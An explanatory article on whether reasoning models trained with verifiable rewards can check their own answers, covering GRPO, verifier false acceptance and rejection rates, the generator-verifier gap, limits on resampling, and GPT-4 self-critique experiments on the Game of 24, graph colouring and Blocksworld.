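# Whether reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards can reliably check their own work

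## What it means for a model to check its own work

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which are trained to write a long reasoning trace, in which they work through the problem, before giving a final answer. In the trace, the models often go back over an earlier line, find a mistake and change their approach. This behavior developed without anyone programming it in, during reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts and rewards make the better ones more likely.

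The Game of 24 gives a small case of an answer and a check. A player gets four numbers and must make 24 from them by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using every number exactly once. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the numbers 1, 1, 4 and 6. One of its answers was (6 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 24. But 6 − 1 is 5, 4 − 1 is 3, and 5 × 3 is 15. Another was 6 ÷ (1 ÷ 4), which does come to 24 but leaves out one of the 1s. Exposing either error takes a few seconds of arithmetic and no idea of how to solve the puzzle. (A right answer is 4 × 6 × 1 × 1.)

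GPT-4 was the solver here, meaning the model that produces an answer. The verifier, which judges whether the answer is correct, was a short program built on SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A verifier can also be a language model, and when a model judges its own answer, this is usually called self-verification.

A verifier can make two kinds of error. It makes a false acceptance if it checks only the value of the expression and passes 6 ÷ (1 ÷ 4), and a false rejection if it misreads the notation of 4 × 6 × 1 × 1 and rejects it. Most papers call these false positives and false negatives. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. A single accuracy figure combines the two errors and can make a useless verifier look good. When a solver is right nine times in ten, a verifier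 that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its false acceptance rate is 100%. Real verifiers can also make one error much more often than the other. When models judged their own answers to questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that the odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher on wrong answers than on right ones.

### Training on answers that a program can mark

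*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training a model with rewards from a program that checks its answers. Earlier methods scored answers with a reward model, a second neural network trained to imitate human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a fixed function that compares an answer with a known one or tests whether it meets stated constraints.

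What such a function checks depends on the task. In the puzzle Countdown, which *LLM-First Search* (2025) describes as a generalisation of the Game of 24, the player combines a list of numbers to reach any given target. The marking program in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reads the derivation line by line and checks that each operation is correct, no input number appears more than once, and the last result equals the target.

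Most RLVR uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024); *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the workhorse of the field. One round goes as follows. The model writes a group of *G* separate answers to the same problem. The program gives each answer a reward *r*, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The algorithm then turns each reward into an "advantage", which measures how far that answer did better or worse than its group:

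$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - m}{d}$$

Here *m* is the mean of the group's rewards and *d* is their standard deviation. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. It caps how much any single update can gain by shifting those probabilities.

Suppose a model in training samples four answers to 1, 1, 4, 6, three of them the same wrong answers GPT-4 gave and one correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

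| Sampled answer | What the program finds | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6 − 1) × (4 − 1) | comes to 15 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 6 ÷ (1 ÷ 4) | leaves out a 1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 6 × (4 − 1) − 1 | comes to 17 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 × 6 × 1 × 1 | correct | 1 | +1.73 |

Training strongly reinforces the one correct answer and discourages each of the three wrong ones less strongly. If two of the four had been right, the advantages would have been +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every answer would have matched the average score, and *RePO* (2025) notes that the advantage is then zero. The model therefore learns only from problems it solves some of the time.

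When the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, including the reasoning tokens. If the final answer is correct, the update makes a sentence such as "let me check that" more likely, whether or not the check was careful or relevant. It makes even a sound check less likely if the answer is wrong for some other reason. Helpful checks should become more likely on average because they appear more often in responses with correct answers, but the reward does not assess the checks themselves.

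*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek ran this procedure at scale. Its engineers started with a base model that had not been fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning, and at each step they sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its working and answer between the right tags. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer and began to include verification, reconsideration of earlier steps and alternative approaches. Partway through training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent.

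The program that graded the model's answers during training is not released with the model. For a mathematics problem, that program does little more than compare the answer with an answer key, and Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that a model in real use faces new questions that have no key. For a few tasks, such as the Game of 24, a program can check an answer from the problem statement alone, and a user could run that program at any time. Most of what people ask has no such program. Any checking the trained model does without outside tools has to come from its weights.

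The marking program can also be wrong. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, reworded answers known to be correct without changing their meaning, then ran four widely used verifiers of mathematical answers on them. The verifiers' acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, and many of the rejections were due to trivial differences such as a trailing full stop or a line break. One verifier also accepted wrong answers in a predictable pattern. It allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the true value was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer it could read when the true value was 10,000 or more. A model trained against a verifier like that receives full reward for some wrong answers.

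### Three activities under one name

Researchers use "self-checking", "self-verification" and "self-correction" for at least three different activities.

A model can recheck its work inside the trace, while it is still solving the problem. It writes a candidate answer, reconsiders it by reworking part of it, and either keeps it or moves on. This is called reflection. It is awkward to measure because nobody asks for the check and the model gives no separate verdict, only a final answer. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek-R1 family, against 1–2% for two families without that style of training. Counting phrases doesn't show whether a check caught anything, and it can also miss checks. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) followed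 a small Qwen model as it trained on Countdown. Early on, the model wrote remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it dropped the remarks and tried one combination after another until one worked.

Judging a finished answer is a separate task, in which the same model receives the problem and a proposed answer in a fresh prompt and must decide whether the answer is correct. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, the judge sees the solver's answer but none of the solver's rechecking. It reasons in writing and ends with "correct" or "incorrect", so it is easy to compute how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats solving and judging as two training tasks with separate rewards, whereas ordinary RLVR rewards only solving. For solving, the program compares the model's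 answer with the reference answer. For judging, it compares the model's verdict with the true label of the answer under review.

In a loop of judging and revising, the verdict feeds back into another attempt. Stechly and colleagues built one in which GPT-4 answered, a second query asked GPT-4 to assess the answer, and the process stopped if the assessment was favourable. If it was not, the criticism went into a new prompt along with the whole history of earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. One model thus did three jobs, as guesser, judge and critic. (The same group's LLM-Modulo design gives the judging to external checkers instead.)

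A finding about one of these activities may not apply to the others. A model that corrects its easy mistakes while solving leaves only the errors it failed to notice, so it may look like a poor judge of finished answers in a fresh prompt even though its rechecking is effective. A loop can fail even with a decent judge if the criticism misleads the solver, or if a single mistaken rejection discards a right answer that the solver never finds again. A loop can also improve on the first answer simply because the solver got another try with its earlier attempt in view, even if the judge's verdict didn't help.

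### Meanings of "reliable"

A verifier should accept few wrong answers and reject few right ones. These goals conflict, since a verifier can always avoid false acceptances by rejecting whatever it is unsure of. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that judge a chain of reasoning step by step. It argues that false acceptances usually do more harm, because the system goes on to build on the bad step, whereas after a false rejection it can ask the solver to try again. It also proves that, for some families of verifiers, permitting a single extra false acceptance removes an arbitrarily large number of false rejections. The argument for caution assumes that another attempt takes little compute and has a fair chance of success. If the solver gets a problem right only one time in a thousand, a false rejection discards a correct answer that may take many more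 attempts to reproduce.

Someone who only wants better answers may care about how much accuracy the verifier adds, rather than about either rate for its own sake. Lu and colleagues call this verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts minus the accuracy of the solver without it. Verifier gain depends as much on the solver as on the verifier. As an example, we can pair an imaginary verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones with three different solvers.

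| Solver's accuracy | Answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 33% | +23 points |
| 60% | 62% | 87% | +27 points |
| 95% | 86.5% | 98.8% | +4 points |

The verifier more than triples the weakest solver's accuracy, but two out of three answers it accepts from that solver are wrong. It adds hardly anything to the strongest solver's accuracy, which had little room to improve. So the size of the gain does not by itself show how well the verifier judges answers or whether an accepted answer can be trusted.

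In the most demanding sense, checking requires a sound verifier, one that is guaranteed never to accept a wrong answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a proof checker, which passes only correct proofs. The paper contrasts it with unit tests (sample inputs on which a program must behave properly) and language models acting as judges, both of which sometimes pass wrong answers. A sound verifier can still reject correct answers, and even one that rejects every answer is sound.

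Even an error rate of zero is not a guarantee, because an error rate is an average over answers from a particular source and holds only for answers from that source. Soundness is a guarantee about every possible answer, including those from a solver searching for something the verifier will accept. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) states the interactive-proof definition of soundness as a condition that must hold against any cheating prover. The definition allows a small chance of error, but that chance comes from the verifier's own random challenges and stays small however the prover behaves.

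The difference between a low average error rate and soundness matters once a solver can retry. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver that changes a step and resubmits each time the verifier returns "incorrect", until something passes. A low average error rate then doesn't guarantee that the accepted answer is right, because the verifier has judged many attempts and the later ones may look unlike its training data. Suppose a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers and a solver produces only wrong answers. If the verdicts are independent, the verifier has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of a hundred attempts. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, however many the solver submits.

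Testing cannot prove that a model is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer. If a model judged 3,000 wrong answers and accepted none, we could say with 95% confidence that its false acceptance rate was below about one in a thousand for answers drawn in the same way. Proving soundness would require an argument about how the model works. Such arguments exist for short programs that evaluate arithmetic, but nobody has one for a large neural network's judgement of free text.

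Even a proven guarantee covers only the rule that the verifier enforces. The Countdown program described earlier allows each number to appear at most once, which is the correct rule for Countdown. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* reuses the program for the Game of 24, with a target of 24. As described in the paper, the program would accept 6 ÷ (1 ÷ 4), which equals 24 but uses only three numbers, although the Game of 24 requires all four.

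During RLVR training, a program outside the model marks its answers. After training, the model works without that program. Can it then tell its right answers from its wrong ones on problems that nobody has marked? If it can, how often does it accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and does the checking work inside the reasoning trace, in a fresh prompt, in a revision loop, or in all three?

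## Is checking easier than solving?

Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding one, and this is the main theoretical reason to expect that a model could catch its own mistakes. In computational complexity theory, the class NP consists of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to give each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points share a colour. With 20 points and three colours there are about 3.5 billion colourings, but a checker has to look at no more than 190 connections. The checker that Stechly and colleagues wrote for this task is a single loop in Python.

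If checking is also easier than solving for language models, a model that rarely finds a solution could still recognise one, and it could guess and check until it succeeded. Stechly and colleagues traced much of the early optimism about self-critique to this assumption. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) still makes it, calling the ease of checking the only free lunch for people trying to build better verifiers.

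Stechly and colleagues replied that a task's complexity affects a system that runs an algorithm for it. If GPT-4 instead works by approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles its training data, then the number of steps an algorithm would need should have little effect on how well GPT-4 performs. It would check colourings well if its training data contained many similar checks, and badly otherwise.

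### Has the network learned the check?

The theory guarantees that a fast checking algorithm exists, but not that a particular network has learned it or can run it without errors on a long input.

Much of what people ask models also falls outside the theory. NP is defined by how work grows with problem size, so it implies little about a puzzle of fixed size such as the Game of 24, where a program can try every expression. It also requires a solution that contains the evidence needed to check it, as a colouring does. A judge who sees only the number 42 as the answer to a competition problem may have no better way to check it than solving the problem again.

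In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the complexity argument on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Sudoku is hard to solve on large grids but easy to check. Each model wrote 128 answers to every puzzle and judged each one after reasoning in writing, and the researchers kept the answers it rated well. In the Qwen-2 family, the three smaller models solved about 2% of the puzzles or fewer, and filtering changed their accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. Most models benefited from filtering on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, even though checking saves less work over solving there than it does in Sudoku. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of checked arithmetic during training but very little checked Sudoku.

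The smaller models' failure supports Stechly and colleagues' argument, because an easy checking algorithm existed and the models could not use it. The largest model's result is harder to explain by retrieval alone, since its accuracy nearly tripled on a task for which it had probably seen few worked checks. All the models were base models with no reasoning training, so the experiment does not show what reinforcement learning adds.

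Checking can be easier than answering even when the task is only to retrieve a fact, because recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to judge a proposed version of a fact before they could state it, and this gap usually disappeared with more training. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but often kept accepting the old one, so for those facts they were better at answering than at checking.

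Song and colleagues found that filtering added less than one point of accuracy on factual trivia at every model size. This is compatible with the result from Davidson and colleagues, who supplied the wrong answers, because the models in Song and colleagues' study had to reject wrong answers they had just produced themselves.

### From error rates to a gap

Song and colleagues define the generator-verifier gap by what a verifier's judgments add to a solver's results. Write *J*(*f*) for the average score of a solver *f*, and *f*[*w*(*û*<sub>*g*</sub>)] for the same solver after reweighting its answers according to the scores that a verifier *g* gives them. Then

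$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

When answers are either right or wrong, *J* is accuracy, and the simplest reweighting keeps only the accepted answers. In self-verification, *f* and *g* are the same model.

The verifier gain of Lu and colleagues is closely related: it is precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) minus the solver's accuracy. Precision follows from three numbers. Suppose the solver is right with probability *p*, and the verifier accepts a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones. (So *b* is the false acceptance rate, and 1 − *a* is the false rejection rate.) Right answers that pass make up *pa* of the total, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − *p*)*b*. Therefore

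$$\text{precision} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

The gain is positive whenever the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, even by a little.

If a solver is 60% accurate and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, then 54 right and 16 wrong answers out of 100 pass. Precision is therefore 54/70, or 77.1%, a gain of 17.1 points over the solver's accuracy. The other two rows below use a solver that is 90% accurate.

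| Solver's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Verifier gain | Gain as a share of the solver's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 77.1% | 17.1 points | 43% |
| 90% | 98% | 70% | 92.6% | 2.6 points | 26% |
| 90% | 98% | 40% | 95.7% | 5.7 points | 57% |

The gain falls from 17.1 to 2.6 points between the first two rows for two reasons. The better solver leaves fewer errors to remove, which alone would have reduced the gain to 5.7 points. The verifier also accepts a larger share of the remaining errors. A small gain can therefore mean that there was little left to fix, that the verifier got worse, or both. To account for this, Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In their example, a solver that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its few remaining mistakes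 are probably subtle.

A better solver plausibly makes errors that are harder to catch. When Song and colleagues kept the same verifier but used more capable solvers, the gap shrank. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found on three sets of programming problems that verifiers accept a larger share of wrong programs when a more capable model wrote them.

### What a reward for the final answer pays for

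Because RLVR rewards only the final answer, a check inside the reasoning trace earns something only if it changes that answer for the better.

Suppose that a model's first answer is right with probability *p*. If the answer is wrong, rechecking catches the error with probability *d*, and the model then repairs it with probability *r*. If the answer is right, rechecking raises a false alarm with probability *f*, and the alarm leads the model to spoil the answer with probability *h*. The expected change in accuracy is

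$$(1-p)\,dr - p\,fh$$

In a made-up example, a model catches half of its errors and fixes half of the ones it catches. It wrongly flags only 10% of its right answers and makes half of those wrong.

| First answers right | Gained by repairs | Lost to false alarms | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 points | 2.5 points | +10.0 points |
| 80% | 5.0 points | 4.0 points | +1.0 point |
| 90% | 2.5 points | 4.5 points | −2.0 points |
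| 95% | 1.25 points | 4.75 points | −3.5 points |

The model checks equally well in every row. Rechecking stops helping once accuracy reaches *dr*/(*dr* + *fh*), which is 83% here, because there are then too few errors to fix to make up for the false alarms.

Measurements on real models fit the same arithmetic. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models each question a second time, showing them their first answer, and recorded how often they fixed wrong answers and kept right ones. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B fixed 45% of its wrong answers and changed 8% of its right answers to wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 24% and spoiled only 3%, but it started at 93.6% and had few wrong answers to fix, so its accuracy fell to 92.1%. A model with high starting accuracy can still gain if it spoils few enough right answers. Qwen2.5-72B started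 at 95.7% and fixed only 7.5% of its wrong answers, but it improved slightly because it spoiled just 0.1% of its right ones.

Prompting a model to look harder for errors doesn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues did this with Llama3-8B on GSM8K, the model corrected 48% of its wrong answers but made 22% of its right ones wrong. By the formula, those rates would lower its accuracy from 71% to about 69%.

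Repeated rechecking moves accuracy towards the break-even point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that if the rates of fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones stay constant from round to round, accuracy converges to *dr*/(*dr* + *fh*) wherever it starts. They followed eight models through five rounds, and the predicted curves fit well. A model that starts above this limit declines towards it, although the paper calls the limit an upper bound. GPT-4 Turbo's rates on GSM8K put its limit at about 88%, so on this theory further rounds would have lowered its accuracy by several more points.

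The formula implies that training does not reward a correct verdict in itself. A model that correctly confirms a right answer gets no more reward than one that never checked it. A model that notices an error but cannot repair it gets no reward for that, since *d* counts only when multiplied by *r*. As accuracy rises during training, false alarms reduce the total reward more and missed errors reduce it less, so the reward increasingly favours a model that leaves its answers alone. Such a model might accept most wrong answers when used as a judge.

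Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini models to answer, reconsider and answer again. Training that rewarded only correctness tended to produce a model that gave its best answer first and changed little or nothing on the second attempt. They got real revisions by first training the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, and then adding a bonus, absent from ordinary RLVR, for improvement between the two attempts.

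The calculation assumes that the model rechecks everything at the same rate. A model that can tell when it is unsure could recheck only then, when *p* is low and the sum is positive. Final-answer rewards would encourage this selective rechecking, so they can teach useful checking, but mainly on problems where the model expects to be wrong and has a fair chance of doing better.

### Errors that the solver and the judge share

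A model checking its own work sees the wrong answers that were plausible enough for it to generate. Some are slips, such as a miscopied digit, which a second look has a good chance of catching because the model would usually get that step right. Others come from misreading the question or from something false the model has learned. The checker has the same weights as the solver, so it is likely to make the same mistake and accept the answer.

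Separate models share some of these blind spots. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the rates at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B solved individual mathematics problems, so the two models mostly struggled with the same problems. A third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote reduces occasional errors, but it can make errors that recur across votes more frequent. In the earlier example, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Suppose half of the wrong answers are convincing and fool the judge 80% of the time, while the other half never fool it. With enough votes, the judge accepts every right answer and every convincing wrong one. False acceptance rises from 40% to 50%, and precision falls from 77.1% to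 75%. Iyengar proves that, in general, voting lowers precision when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### The ceiling on resampling

Given enough tries, a solver will produce a right answer to any problem it has some chance of solving. But each retry also gives an imperfect verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer, and Stroebl and colleagues point out that no amount of computing power removes that risk.

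Iyengar gives the exact formula. Let *s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* be the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt. If the system makes *N* attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random, its chance of being right is

$$S_N = \frac{pa}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The fraction in front is the precision, which stays constant. For the solver with 60% accuracy and the verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, success rises from 54% with one attempt to 70.2% with two and 77.0% with five. It can never exceed 77.1%, even though there is a 99% chance that the solver has written at least one right answer by the fifth attempt.

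If a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is higher than a weak model's precision, the weak model cannot match it by resampling, however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found that this was true of several models compared with GPT-4o on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, when they used the standard unit tests to check solutions and a more thorough set of tests to determine which were actually correct.

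Real problems also differ in difficulty, which makes later attempts less trustworthy. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B. They treat 58% of tasks as easy, with 87% of attempts right, and the rest as hard, with 13% right. The unit tests pass every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is then right 84% of the time. This falls to 58% for the second attempt and 42% for the third, because the tasks still unsolved by then are mostly hard. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, it was best for each of the four models they plotted to stop after five attempts or fewer, even if computing were free.

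The two measures defined earlier give different results in this example. If we pool the first attempts that pass, precision is 84% and the verifier gain is 28 points. If the solver instead keeps trying on every task until something passes, accuracy settles at about 72%, a gain of only 16 points. The gain is smaller because hard tasks contribute few answers to the pool, but with repeated attempts each one eventually ends with an accepted program, which is usually wrong. Song and colleagues' gap reweights answers problem by problem, so it gives the smaller figure. Lu and colleagues describe precision as the accuracy that resampling approaches. This is exact only when all problems are equally hard, but across 144 pairs of models they found that verifier gain predicted the results of up to ten attempts well.

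A verifier that scores answers can do better than one that only accepts or rejects them, since the system can submit the highest-scoring answer. Its success then depends on how often the very highest scores go to right answers. Reddy M and Karmakar tested a simple learned verifier that ranked programs by their surface features in a small programming exercise. The true quality of its choices improved up to about 512 candidates, then fell sharply until, at 2,048, they were barely better than a random pick. With more candidates, the verifier was more likely to encounter a program that it mistakenly scored highly. A verifier that ran the programs kept improving over the same range.

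### Sharpening

A model that judges itself without outside help has no obvious source of improvement. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that a model cannot create new information by processing its own outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that the information is already in the model but takes a lot of computation to extract. They describe self-improvement as "sharpening", which shifts the model towards the answers it rates most highly.

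The simplest self-rating that Huang and colleagues use is the probability the model assigns to a whole answer. A model can easily compute this for any given answer, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case. Picking the most likely token at each step doesn't always find it, because a likely first token can lead to unlikely continuations. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than choosing token by token. They also trained some of the models on the selected answers, which kept much of the benefit without the extra sampling.

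This version of the complexity argument avoids part of the objection from retrieval. A language model computes probabilities by construction, so it does not need to have learned a checking algorithm for the task. But it checks how likely an answer is under the model, and a likely answer may be incorrect. Sharpening helps only where the model's most confident answers tend to be right, and where they are wrong it makes the model more consistently wrong. It also depends on coverage, the probability the model already gives its best answer. If that probability is one in a thousand, a sampling method needs roughly a thousand samples to find that answer.

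RLVR avoids this limit during training because a program marks the answers, but the limit returns when the model later checks its own work. Training may also have already made some of the improvements that self-checking could once have made, leaving the model less to gain from it. Song and colleagues saw this happen when they repeatedly trained models on answers the models had approved. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models' first answers improved, but their samples became less varied, and with many attempts per question they were less likely to produce any right answer.

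## Tests of GPT-4 on plans and puzzles, and the case for external checkers

In 2023, many researchers expected language models to get better by criticising their own answers. *Reflexion*, by Shinn and colleagues, reported that models learned complex tasks in a few trials by writing reflections on their failures. *Self-Refine*, by Madaan and colleagues, reported that a model could often give useful feedback on its own poor first answer and then improve it. Groups at Google DeepMind and Arizona State University soon tested the idea under stricter conditions, with GPT-4 and other models of its generation. They found that self-criticism usually helped little and sometimes made results worse. All of these models predate RLVR, so the results are a baseline for judging what that training changed.

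### Gains that came from the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of the reported gains from self-correction came from using the answer key. In *Reflexion* and a similar study by Kim and colleagues, revision stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the key. The model could not then change a right answer to a wrong one, but in real use there is no key to tell it when to stop.

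Huang and colleagues asked each model a question, asked it to review its answer for problems, and then asked the question again with the review in context. They first ran tests that used the answer key to decide when to stop, then tests without it, allowing up to two rounds in each. Besides GSM8K, they used CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

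| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The largest gain came on multiple-choice questions, where Stechly and colleagues note that anyone told which guesses are wrong can find the answer by elimination. Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its answers on GSM8K, and when it changed an answer, it more often made a right one wrong than corrected a wrong one.

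The harm from self-review depended on the model and the prompt. Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to "find problems" with its answer, which suggests that there are some. They also tried three neutral prompts with GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best of them, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA, a loss of one question out of 200 on each. With the same prompt, Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 41.5% on GSM8K. The study is therefore good evidence that self-correction did not help the stronger models, but weaker evidence that it harmed them.

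The problem with *Self-Refine* was the first prompt. One of its tasks was to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly say that the passage had to include all of them. The feedback prompt then asked the model which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with GPT-3.5, coverage of the concepts rose from 53.0% to 61.1% after self-correction. When they added the missing requirement to the first prompt, coverage started at 81.8% and fell to 75.1% after self-correction.

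In the same paper, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers over two rounds, producing nine responses, and scored 83.0% on GSM8K. A majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

### GPT-4 on four tasks with exact checkers

GPT-4 already answered most school arithmetic correctly and may have seen many of the test questions in training. Stechly and colleagues therefore chose four tasks for which a program can check any answer exactly and researchers can generate new problems at will. Two of these, the Game of 24 and graph colouring, appeared earlier, and the other two are planning problems.

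In Blocksworld, a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time between a table and stacks of other blocks. The hand must be empty to lift a block, and the block must have nothing on top of it. A plan is a sequence of moves that turns the starting arrangement into the goal. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave 50 people a random problem each, and 39 of them produced a valid plan. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the 600 problems.

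Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules as Blocksworld but uses misleading names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Drew McDermott introduced this kind of renaming at the 1998 International Planning Competition to ensure that the competing programs did not rely on names. It doesn't affect an ordinary planning program, which searches through possible moves. Given the rules but no worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems with the ordinary names and one with the misleading names. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) interprets this drop as a sign that GPT-4 was retrieving approximate matches to familiar text. The renaming may also make the rules harder to follow. The human volunteers saw only the ordinary version, so nobody knows how much the renaming would have lowered their scores.

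The sound verifier for both kinds of Blocksworld was VAL, a plan checker from 2004. VAL needs a description of the task in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). For each action, the description lists preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which become true or false afterwards. VAL goes through the plan move by move and accepts it only if every precondition holds and the goal is true at the end.

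Stechly and colleagues ran the self-critique loop for up to 15 rounds on 100 problems of each kind. They then replaced GPT-4's judgments with those of the sound verifier. In some runs the verifier gave only a yes or no, and in others it also identified the first error. In the last two columns, GPT-4 received no feedback. It was given the original prompt up to 15 or 25 times, and the verifier picked out a correct answer if there was one.

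| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Sound verifier, yes/no | Sound verifier, first error named | 15 fresh samples | 25 fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. Two of those drops were two and four problems out of 100, which could be due to chance. The drop in graph colouring is too large to be due to chance, and the 15-point gain in Blocksworld probably is too.

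### What GPT-4 got wrong as a verifier

In an earlier graph-colouring experiment, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*) found that GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point in 40 of 100 runs but never recognised one as correct when it checked its own work. In 39 of the 40, it wrongly reported that some pairs of points were connected and shared a colour, then gave a worse answer. The other run ended correctly only because it reached the round limit just after the correct colouring appeared.

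To test GPT-4 as a verifier separately, Stechly and colleagues had it judge sets of candidate answers. They constructed most of the candidates themselves, for example by recolouring one point of a correct colouring, and took the rest from GPT-4's output. The last column of the table below gives the accuracy of a verifier that rejects everything.

| Task | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy of rejecting everything |
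|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 87.0% | 10.4% | 20.7% | 74.9% |
| Graph colouring | 72.4% | 6.5% | 95.8% | 76.4% |
| Blocksworld | 71.8% | 18.6% | 15.5% | 69.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 79.6% | 0.5% | 97.1% | 79.4% |

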